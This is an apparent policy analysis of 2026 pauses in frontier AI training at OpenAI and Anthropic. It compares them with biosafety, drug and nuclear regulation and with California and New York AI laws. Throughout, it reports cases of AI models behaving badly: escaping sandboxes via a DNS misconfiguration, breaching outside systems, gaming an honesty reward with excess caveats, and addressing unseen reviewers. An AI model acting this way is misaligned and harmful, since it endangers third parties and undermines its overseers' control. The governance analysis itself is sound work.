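OpenAI's broadest halt followed an incident on 20 September. The Chinese technology outlet IT之家 reports that a research model in training exploited a misconfiguration in DNS, the system that translates website names into network addresses, and gained limited internet access. InfoCom, citing TechCrunch, links the halt to several incidents, including unauthorised access to government websites. It also reports that users' images leaked when the agent reached an outside chatbot.

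OpenAI stopped the run and then paused other work on its most capable models. *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (Press Trust of India, September 2026) quotes the company as pausing "all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use (defined broadly)". If "with tool-use" applies to all three activities, pretraining could have continued. If it applies only to inference, OpenAI stopped all training of these models. Either way, the pause covered some internal use as well as training.

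According to IT之家, OpenAI disclosed on 18 November that it had stopped training and evaluation for 11 days. Counting from the incident, training resumed on 1 October. The Associated Press (September 2026), in *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites...*, reported that OpenAI would resume only when it was confident that additional safeguards were in place. OpenAI itself judged whether it had met that condition, and the outside assessors it announced in November came too late to observe the pause.

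### Anthropic before and after the July incidents

Anthropic interrupted its training in the spring, before the incidents that made such measures common. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that staff noticed in February that Mythos Preview was writing notes to "the reviewer" on tasks that mentioned no reviewer. The model was also gaming a reward for honesty by adding excessive caveats. Anthropic discarded three days of training, returned to an earlier checkpoint and changed the tasks. This removed the learned behaviour, which stopping the run alone would not have done.

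In April, Anthropic stopped changing its reinforcement learning environments for about a month. These are the tasks and software in which models train. The company had been producing environments faster than it could check them, and some runs had accidentally trained on the model's written reasoning, which might teach a model to hide what it is thinking. During the freeze, Anthropic flagged over 10% of the environments in use and reinstated them only after repairs. It describes this as a freeze on changes, so training may have continued on other environments.

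Anthropic went further after discovering in July that its models had breached outside organisations. It paused external cyber evaluations of unreleased models and briefly paused internal ones. Before resuming, it added a classifier that blocks attempts to escape a test environment and asked outside testers to adopt new precautions. These include checking before each evaluation that the model cannot reach the internet and that the task is solvable.

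The company also paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments for several weeks. By 31 August most reinforcement learning had resumed, but some environments were still waiting for manual review or a better classifier. In an experiment, Anthropic trained a model on 80 environments that allowed cheating. In simulations, that model broke out of its sandbox and attacked other systems. This result supports pausing faulty environments, because a model that keeps training on them may become more dangerous.

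Outsiders learned of these pauses late. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), published on 19 August, reports Anthropic's claim that its guardrails prevented the misbehaviour that might require a pause like OpenAI's. Twelve days later, Anthropic disclosed that it had paused some of its training for several weeks, so the pause had probably begun before Axios published the claim. The two statements may be compatible if Anthropic meant that it did not need so broad a pause, but anyone who relied on the first would have misunderstood what the company was doing.

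### Anthropic's pretraining delay

Anthropic's delay in November is different because the pretraining run had not yet begun. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei's explanation that the next generation of models required better alignment and security than Anthropic then had. The company therefore moved the start of pretraining from November to January. Amodei says the delay was not caused by an incident or a credible concern about one.

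Earlier incidents may still have influenced the higher standard. In August, Anthropic wrote that the July incidents had shown that its cybersecurity defences were even more urgent than it had believed. Amodei's statement is consistent with this if he meant that nothing new had gone wrong.

Mathur reports that during the delay, Anthropic moved dozens of technical staff to safety work, with more than 100 others to follow. It also built highly restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models. In January, Anthropic will extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its progress, according to Tahiti Infos' *Anthropic a ralenti le rythme de développement de ses nouveaux modèles d‘IA*. Tech Trenches objects that Anthropic alone decides what counts as satisfactory.

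Anthropic restricted release at the same time. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that the company paused the general release of new frontier models. Tech Trenches describes a narrower pause on some newer models until Anthropic improves its misuse classifiers.

These two measures roughly correspond to different risks. Anthropic held back models from the public because of the risk of misuse, and delayed a new model because of alignment concerns and the possible theft of its weights.

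### Whether OpenAI followed its own halt clause

Astra was the first model to test OpenAI's promise to halt further development at Critical until it has specified adequate safeguards.

On the night of 6 August, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra. The next day, it announced stricter controls, including isolated test environments, limited network access, stronger protection of the weights and monitoring of every use of Astra as an agent. It paused only the Astra work that did not yet meet the new requirements. By 18 August, some training and evaluation met the requirements, but a significant number of workloads remained paused.

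On 1 September, OpenAI confirmed that Astra was Critical. In expert-led tests, the model had found unknown flaws in a hardened browser and combined them into a working attack that escaped the browser's sandbox. OpenAI also said Astra's safeguards were sufficient for release but declined to give a date, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). OpenAI began releasing the model two days later.

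Whether this complied with the framework depends on when the duty to halt began, what had to stop, and what OpenAI had to do before continuing:

| When the duty began | What had to stop | What would end the halt | Did OpenAI comply? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 September, when OpenAI confirmed the level | All training of Astra | Specifying safeguards | Yes, because it had set them out by then |
| 7 August, when OpenAI could not rule it out | Work without adequate safeguards | Each workload meeting the new controls | Yes, if the controls were adequate |
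| 7 August | All training of Astra | Specifying safeguards | Only if the controls announced that day amounted to a Critical standard |
| 7 August | All training of Astra | Having all the safeguards in place | No, because some training continued while OpenAI was still introducing them |
| Whenever Astra actually gained the ability | All training of Astra | Specifying safeguards | No, if OpenAI trained it further before specifying them |

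The first reading is the most generous to OpenAI, and it fits the text, since the clause applies when a model has reached Critical, not when it only might have reached it. But under this reading, a company could delay confirming the level until its safeguards were ready, and the clause would never stop anything. The evidence doesn't show that OpenAI delayed for this reason. It spent those weeks on further tests and published its suspicion immediately.

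OpenAI also seems to have treated the suspicion as enough to require some response. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the company would slow Astra's development until it had the right safeguards, "as required by the company's preparedness framework". That supports 7 August as the starting date, but slowing down is less than the halt OpenAI promises in the framework.

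The second reading fits OpenAI's conduct best. The company wrote on 7 August that it was taking these steps so that "further development of this model happens safely and securely". It was therefore openly continuing development that the clause, read literally, would stop. The framework's broader aim is for OpenAI to have safeguards that sufficiently minimise the risk while a Critical model is in development, and stopping only unprotected work could achieve that.

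The third reading depends on how complete the standard was in early August. OpenAI later said that it had held back larger runs for future versions of Astra while it "established higher bars" for their training environment. This suggests that on 7 August it did not yet have a standard covering training at every scale, though it may have had an adequate one for the smaller runs that continued.

Astra may have gained the ability before the August tests revealed it, and any training in that period happened without safeguards designed for a Critical model. OpenAI could not have halted in response to an ability it did not know about, so such training would reflect a failure of early warning more than a broken promise.

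OpenAI's actions probably fit the purpose of its framework but not the ordinary meaning of "halt". A complete halt from 7 August until OpenAI formally designated Astra as Critical would have stopped the model's training for 25 days. Instead, OpenAI continued the work it considered safe and restarted the large run four days before confirming that Astra was Critical. By the time of the formal designation, it was already training a future version.

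OpenAI's decision to continue some training may have been reasonable. In a test modelled on the Hugging Face incident, GPT-5.6 Sol without its usual safeguards tried to compromise the surrounding systems in 56% of attempts, whereas Astra never did. Stopping all training might have slowed such improvements. But OpenAI designed the test, set the standard for resuming and judged whether it had met that standard. Nobody outside the company could confirm that the continuing Astra work met the new controls.

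Outsiders have little to enforce when a company has kept its promise under some readings and broken it under others. OpenAI could reduce the ambiguity by stating that a suspected Critical capability triggers the clause and listing which training may continue and under what conditions.

### What triggered the halts

The main halts from July onwards show how often an incident came first:

| Halt | Main trigger | What continued | Length |
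|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: research runs with tools | Incident | Work that met the new controls | Not disclosed; varied by workload |
| OpenAI: reinforcement learning on models for release | Incident | Work outside this category | Two weeks |
| OpenAI: Astra work below the new standard | Possible threshold | Astra work that met the standard | Varied by workload |
| OpenAI: largest reinforcement learning run | Incident and possible threshold | Smaller runs | Probably 10 to 40 days |
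| Anthropic: cyber evaluations and higher-risk training environments | Incidents | Other training | Several weeks for the training environments |
| OpenAI: most capable models | Incident | Work on less capable models | 11 days |
| Anthropic: pretraining | Higher internal standard | Other research and some releases | At least six weeks |

OpenAI disputes that it was merely reacting to the incident, and Axios reports that the company described its new measures as part of a broader tightening as models became more capable. But the order of events suggests that the incident mattered more at first. In the week of 7 August, an OpenAI employee told a security conference that the company was "consciously slowing down research to enhance security". OpenAI had reached its conclusion about Astra only on the night of 6 August, so at least part of the slowdown had probably begun before then.

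A capability threshold directly caused only one of these halts and contributed to another, both at OpenAI. Anthropic attributed its halts to incidents and a higher standard, and its policy had no cyber threshold that could have triggered them.

Incidents have more effect because they give executives evidence they can't easily dismiss, and because a second breach soon after the first would damage the company much more. But some dangers may not produce an incident until it is too late. A thief might copy weights without anyone noticing, and faster AI research can look like success. Anthropic was at or near its automated research threshold by November, but its main response to that danger was the 14-day wait, not a halt to the research.

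The halts also left most development intact. While Anthropic was pausing training environments and OpenAI was holding back runs, both were preparing new models for release. The halts were short, too. OpenAI's framework implies that a generation of progress took about 20 weeks in 2024, and two weeks is a tenth of that.

Short, partial halts may still be the right response to a fault that staff can repair. If the problem is an open network connection, there is little reason to keep training stopped after staff close and test it. Whether a company fixed the problem before resuming is therefore better evidence of its caution than the length of the halt. OpenAI clearly had not fixed the problem when it resumed its tests on 7 July. It did much more extensive work before its restart on 28 August, but the September incident showed that some gaps remained.

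### Whether a developer would halt alone

OpenAI paused important training in August and September 2026 without any agreement that others would do the same, and Anthropic unilaterally postponed pretraining. These events disprove the strongest form of some people's doubt, which is that no developer would stop while its competitors continued. Anthropic argues in its policy that stopping in that situation could be a mistake.

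OpenAI did so while under strong competitive pressure. Yicai, citing other reports, notes that OpenAI's revenue grew 18% in the second quarter of 2026, to $6.7 billion, while its operating loss grew to $12.3 billion. Anthropic's revenue was more than $11.5 billion. A company focused only on the next quarter would have had a strong reason to keep its research at full speed.

But both companies were under outside pressure. After July, OpenAI had to reassure customers, officials and a public that knew its agents had attacked another company. The Insider reports that Senator Bernie Sanders called on leading developers to stop developing AI a week before OpenAI announced the slowdown. Another breach could have led to lawsuits or new laws, so a short pause may have served OpenAI's interests even if its competitors never slowed.

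The halts also did not require either company to give up its position at the frontier. Altman expected the next release to go ahead, Anthropic kept updating its products, and Axios wrote of both companies in August that "neither is stopping". These decisions are therefore weak evidence of whether a developer would accept a six-month halt, or one that let a competitor overtake it.

Lifland argues for a much more demanding step, pausing AI research and development as soon as possible, to gain time and to show China that the United States is serious about an agreement. No developer has done this. Amodei considers a general pause undesirable, so Anthropic's decision not to attempt one reflects its view of the benefits as well as its fear of competitors.

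Anthropic's review in January should provide better evidence of whether the company will halt alone. If its security or alignment work is unfinished, a second delay would hurt the company more than the first, especially if competitors have released better models by then. Delaying again would therefore be a stronger sign that it will halt alone, provided that outsiders can find out what remained unfinished.

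## How biosafety, medicines and nuclear law control research before a product exists

OpenAI and Anthropic decided for themselves when to stop in 2026 and when to resume. In the older fields of biosafety, medicines and nuclear technology, someone outside the organisation often makes that decision, sometimes long before there is a product to sell. The rules below are American.

| Field | Where control begins | Who can stop the work | On what evidence | Why there |
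|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous pathogens | Before the experiment, and for some pathogens before a laboratory may possess them | The researcher, the institution, the funder or a federal regulator | Failing containment, or a judgement that the work may create something more dangerous | Staff and neighbours face the hazard as soon as work starts |
| Medicines | Before the first person receives the drug | The company, an ethics board or the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) | Results from animals and people, or a lack of information | A new compound threatens few people until somebody takes it |
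| Nuclear technology | Before anyone holds the material or builds the reactor | The operator or the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) | Measurements outside the licence's limits, or unsafe conduct | Thieves can steal the material, and a badly built reactor is hard to correct |

AI law in the United States has begun to cover what companies do with models internally, but it mostly requires them to describe and report their precautions. Neither California's law nor New York's lets a regulator stop a training run.

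### Pathogens

A US laboratory needs the protections for its biosafety level in place before work begins. There are four levels, and Anthropic loosely modelled its AI Safety Levels on them. At level 1, staff work on an open bench with microbes that rarely make healthy adults ill. Level 3 is for germs that can cause serious disease when inhaled, such as the bacterium that causes tuberculosis, and requires controlled airflow and restricted entry. At level 4, for viruses such as Ebola, staff wear sealed suits with their own air supply or work through gloves built into sealed cabinets.

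A laboratory must also register with the federal government to possess certain pathogens and toxins, called select agents. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and the Department of Agriculture inspect registered laboratories and can suspend them, and the FBI checks everyone who will have access. Laboratories need separate approval for some experiments, such as making a select agent resistant to a drug that doctors would use against it.

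In July 2019, the CDC stopped select agent work at the US Army's infectious disease institute in Maryland, partly because the institute's system for decontaminating wastewater was unreliable. The CDC acted on evidence that containment was failing, although nobody had fallen ill and the Army knew of no leak outside the laboratory. Most of the AI halts of 2026, by contrast, followed an incident in which containment had already failed.

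The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds much of the country's biomedical research, attaches further conditions to its grants. Institutions that work with genetically modified material must have a biosafety committee and report accidents. According to NIH's *Biosafety and Biosecurity Policy*, they normally have 30 days to report a significant problem. But they must immediately report any accident at level 2 that clearly exposed somebody, and even a potential exposure at levels 3 and 4, where the work is more dangerous.

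NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) proposes replacing the agency's nearly 50-year-old guidelines with a policy that covers biohazards in general, not only genetically modified material. According to NIH's summary of the draft, institutions would report every incident at levels 3 and 4.

### The pause on gain-of-function research

Gain-of-function research gives an organism new or stronger abilities, for example by making a bird flu virus spread more easily between mammals. Scientists do it partly to learn which natural strains to worry about. An accident or theft could start a pandemic.

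In October 2014, after accidents with anthrax and bird flu at federal laboratories, the US government paused new funding for gain-of-function research on influenza and the viruses that cause SARS and MERS. It asked researchers who already had funding to stop voluntarily. The pause lasted more than three years, compared with 11 days for OpenAI's broadest halt in 2026. It ended in December 2017, when the Department of Health and Human Services introduced a special review for experiments that might create a pandemic pathogen.

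A broader policy followed in 2024. The day before it was due to take effect in May 2025, President Trump signed an executive order, the White House's *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research* (2025). It provided for a new suspension of federally funded "dangerous gain-of-function research" and gave officials 120 days to replace the 2024 policy, but they took more than 14 months.

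The United States Government (2026) issued the replacement on 20 July. It bans federal funding for research that could seriously harm society and that seeks, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving any of seven outcomes. These include making a pathogen spread more easily, resist treatment or evade immunity. Research that only might produce such an outcome can receive funding if an independent federal body first reviews it and recommends going ahead.

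NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) states that the suspension will end once the review body and the agencies' guidance are in place. The deadlines fell in October and November 2026. In early September, NIH still listed as paused all the research it had flagged, more than a year after telling researchers to identify it.

Under the new policy, the scientist who leads a project must halt it immediately if at any time the research "may meet" the definition of dangerous gain-of-function, and must notify the institution and the funding agency within 24 hours. Failing to recognise and report such work can lead to a ban of up to five years from federal life sciences funding. Because scientists have an incentive to declare their own work harmless, the review body can audit up to a quarter of these declarations each year.

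If OpenAI's halt clause had used the words "may meet", it would clearly have applied to Astra from 7 August, when OpenAI could not rule out that the model was Critical. That would have settled much of the argument about the clause.

The policy's main weakness is that it does not bind institutions that receive no federal life sciences money. It only encourages them to follow similar procedures, whereas institutions that receive such money must report dangerous work even if they fund it in other ways. The United States Government acknowledges that stopping all such research would take a new law. In November 2026, the law firm Jones Day (2026) still described rules for private research as something officials would explore. The select agent rules bind private laboratories because Congress put them in statute, but they cover only listed agents.

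The policy also leaves most purely computational research unrestricted, including software that designs new biological agents. The ban would therefore cover a federally funded experiment to make a pathogen, but not an AI model that could design it. This is consistent with controlling laboratory work, but it assumes that a design is relatively harmless until somebody builds it. That assumption weakens if many people can get both the design and the equipment.

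Stopping research can also be dangerous. According to Infection Control Today (2026), several infectious disease experts warn that the restrictions could leave the country less prepared for outbreaks. AI developers face a similar problem when a halt interrupts work on detecting or correcting misalignment.

### Medicines

A chemist can make a compound and study it in cells with little more than ordinary laboratory precautions. Animal experiments are subject to some further rules. Before giving the compound to a person, a company must send the FDA its animal results, manufacturing details and a plan for the trial. The company may begin the trial after 30 days unless the agency objects, but an independent ethics board must also approve it.

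The FDA can refuse or stop a trial by imposing a clinical hold if participants would face an unreasonable and significant risk, or if the company has not provided enough information to judge the risk. When the FDA places a running trial on hold, the company cannot enrol anyone new, and existing participants normally stop taking the drug unless stopping would harm them. The company needs the agency's agreement to resume. A partial hold might forbid only higher doses or longer treatment.

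The FDA doesn't have to prove that a drug is dangerous. By contrast, the draft AI bill that Anthropic promoted in Congress would have required the government to prove to a judge that there was an imminent risk. A regulator with the FDA's power could stop a training run because the developer could not show that its monitoring worked.

Drug researchers also use animal tests to calculate a cautious first dose for human trials. Suppose rats show no harm at 50 milligrams of a drug per kilogram of body weight. FDA guidance suggests dividing by about 6.2 to get an equivalent human dose of roughly 8 milligrams per kilogram, then usually dividing by at least ten for safety. With a tenfold reduction, a 60-kilogram volunteer would first receive about 48 milligrams.

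A first human trial can go badly wrong even at a low dose. In London in 2006, six healthy volunteers became critically ill after receiving TGN1412, an experimental antibody, at one five-hundredth of the dose that had appeared safe in animals. Staff had treated them only minutes apart. European guidance now recommends treating one volunteer and waiting before treating others. Anthropic's 24-hour pause before wider internal use of Mythos Preview had a similar purpose.

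A company with permission to test a drug needs separate approval to sell it, based on substantial evidence that the drug works and that its benefits outweigh its risks. The FDA can therefore allow a trial in 50 closely monitored volunteers years before it allows any sales. OpenAI made a comparable distinction when it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra but planned to continue training from the same base model.

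### Nuclear technology

Under nuclear law, a company needs a licence to possess enriched uranium or plutonium, whether or not it plans to build a reactor. If it has more than 700 grams of uranium-235, the type of uranium that most readily sustains a chain reaction, it generally also needs alarms to detect an accidental chain reaction.

An operator also needs the NRC's permission to build a reactor and to run it, through either two separate licences or a combined one. Even with a combined licence, the operator cannot load fuel until the NRC confirms that the plant meets criteria set in advance. The NRC gave that confirmation for Vogtle 3, a reactor in Georgia, in August 2022. The operator loaded fuel in October, started the first chain reaction in March 2023, connected the reactor to the grid in April and began commercial operation at the end of July.

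Operators can start up gradually because they can measure how close a reactor is to a self-sustaining reaction. The measure, *k*, is the average number of further fissions that each fission causes. Below 1, the reaction dies out without an outside source of neutrons, and at 1 it sustains itself, which engineers call criticality. With a steady neutron source, the reactor multiplies the source's neutrons by roughly:

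Multiplication = 1 ÷ (1 − *k*)

| *k* | Multiplication | 1 ÷ multiplication |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 10 | 0.10 |
| 0.95 | 20 | 0.05 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 0.01 |
| 1 | No limit | 0 |

Operators plot the last column as they bring the reactor closer to criticality. The values fall towards zero, so measurements taken safely below criticality help predict when the reactor will reach it.

The licence also requires the operator to shut the reactor down, or take a remedy the licence allows, if the plant no longer meets a required operating condition. If the reactor exceeds a safety limit, the operator must shut it down and cannot restart it without permission from the NRC, which does not lose money while the plant is idle.

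The NRC can also order a shutdown itself. In March 1987 it closed the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. There had been no accident, but the plant stayed shut for about two years.

A reactor remains dangerous after it shuts down. Immediately afterwards, its fuel still gives off about 7% of the heat it produced at full power, so the operator must keep cooling it. Pathogens likewise remain in the freezer during a research pause, and the rules on storing them still apply. A halt to AI development needs a similar rule for the checkpoints that remain, but OpenAI's halt clause doesn't include one.

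### How far the comparison holds

In all three fields, control starts at about the point where people could first be exposed to serious harm. Nuclear law starts somewhat earlier, at construction, because faults in a finished reactor are expensive to correct and its owner will be eager to run it. A company that has spent heavily on a large training run faces similar pressure, which is a good reason to review the safety case before the run starts.

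The dangers of an AI model begin at different times. Misuse by customers begins with release, as the danger from a medicine begins with the first dose. But an agent could escape during training, as a pathogen can escape from a laboratory, and a thief could use stolen weights, like stolen enriched uranium, whatever the owner had planned. METR argues that developers of powerful AI should have strong security long before deployment, as society already requires for dangerous pathogens and nuclear technology.

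Biosafety, medicines and nuclear law control research because a particular organism, drug or material might hurt somebody. None of them controls research because discoveries arrive faster than society can absorb them, so none is a good model for automated AI research. A limit on the pace of AI research would be a largely new kind of rule.

AI also lacks an agreed measure like a dose or *k*. Companies can count the computation they use for training, and both state laws use 10²⁶ operations to identify frontier models. But training computation is more like a reactor's size than its distance from criticality, because two models trained with the same amount can differ greatly in ability and behaviour. Nobody has a formula that converts a sandbox test score into the number of agents a company can safely run or the permissions it can safely give them.

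Biosafety rules control research without such a measure. Research counts as potentially producing a dangerous pathogen if experts would expect that outcome with more than a trivial likelihood. Regulators accept the resulting disputes because a measurement might come only after an outbreak. AI developers could use a similar standard to decide when to halt development, though outsiders would need to check their judgement, as the review body can in biosafety.

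Compliance is harder to check in AI development. Inspectors can see a reactor under construction, count fuel rods and examine a laboratory's air filters. Training is much harder to recognise from outside a data centre, and a company can move a job to another site. Inspectors would have to rely on computing records, or on embedded assessors with enough access to tell what each job does.

The funding pause would be particularly hard to copy for AI because it worked through grants, whereas customers and investors pay for most frontier AI development. The government could put conditions in its AI contracts, but a developer could give up those contracts if halting would cost more than losing them. A halt that binds every developer would require a statute, and the US government concedes that the same is true for gain-of-function research.

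### What state AI laws require

Most requirements of California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, apply to frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Their central duty, described in the California Legislature's analysis, is to write, publish and comply with a safety framework. The law firm Wilson Sonsini notes that this includes reviewing safeguards before extensive internal use.

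The framework must address catastrophic risk from internal use, "including risks resulting from a frontier model circumventing oversight mechanisms", according to the text in the National Law Review. The only internal danger this clause names is a model acting against its developer. California's legislators thus came close to arguing that misalignment needs controls inside the company, while most misuse needs them at release. But the word "including" means the clause can also cover other dangers, such as an executive using a model to cause a catastrophe.

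A developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of its internal-use assessments every three months, unless it sets another reasonable schedule. In 2026, OpenAI's agents first reached the internet without permission in late May and broke into Hugging Face in mid-July, so both events could have fallen between two summaries.

Developers have to report critical safety incidents sooner, but the definition is narrow. According to the California State Assembly's analysis, loss of control or theft of model weights counts if it causes death or bodily injury. A model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring can count without an injury, if this happens outside a test designed to elicit such behaviour and shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. The Hugging Face breach injured nobody, so it would probably have to meet the conditions for deception to count. A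 level 4 laboratory, by contrast, must report an accident that might have exposed one employee.

New York's RAISE Act closely follows California's law. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* lists the same duty to manage risks from internal use, including the risk that models circumvent oversight. One difference, according to the law firm Davis Polk, is that New York requires developers to report incidents within 72 hours, whereas California normally allows 15 days.

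The New York legislature passed a stronger version of the state's frontier AI law in June 2025, which would have prohibited large developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. In March 2026 the state replaced that text with one that, according to Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), tracks California's law in many respects. The original prohibition applied to deployment, so it would not have stopped dangerous training.

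The EU AI Act's duties for general-purpose models largely depend on a company placing a model on the market, although the voluntary code of practice also covers risks during development.

### OpenAI's legal framework

OpenAI wrote its Frontier Governance Framework to meet these laws, but the framework covers less internal use than California's SB 53 does. It applies to models that OpenAI makes available to outsiders, and to internal use only in some cases, for risks "resulting from circumventing oversight mechanisms". SB 53 gives that risk as an example, but OpenAI uses it to define which internal uses the framework covers. An employee's misuse of an unreleased model would seem to fall outside the framework.

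OpenAI's framework describes three tiers of danger from loss of control. At the middle tier, a model can reliably avoid detection, even by monitors that read its reasoning. At the highest, it can also work autonomously for long periods and acquire resources while people try to stop it. OpenAI calls most of these tiers exploratory and does not tie specific safeguards to them.

If a model poses unacceptable risk, OpenAI says it will not deploy the model without further safeguards. If the risk is acceptable, the model "may be approved for continued development and internal use". This could imply that OpenAI would otherwise stop development and internal use, but OpenAI does not explicitly promise that in the framework.

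SB 53 requires a developer to comply with its published framework, and OpenAI designates the Frontier Governance Framework as that document. OpenAI's promise to halt development at Critical is in the separate Preparedness Framework, so California probably could not enforce it in the same way as the rule against deployment. SB 53 also forbids materially false or misleading statements about how a company manages catastrophic risk. That might cover a company that secretly broke its promise, but not one that openly interpreted it loosely.

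Even a clear violation would cost OpenAI little, since California can seek up to $1 million for each one, about 20 minutes of the company's revenue in the second quarter of 2026. OpenAI can also change its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Moving the halt clause into the legal framework would still help, because a state attorney general could then question OpenAI's interpretation of it in court.
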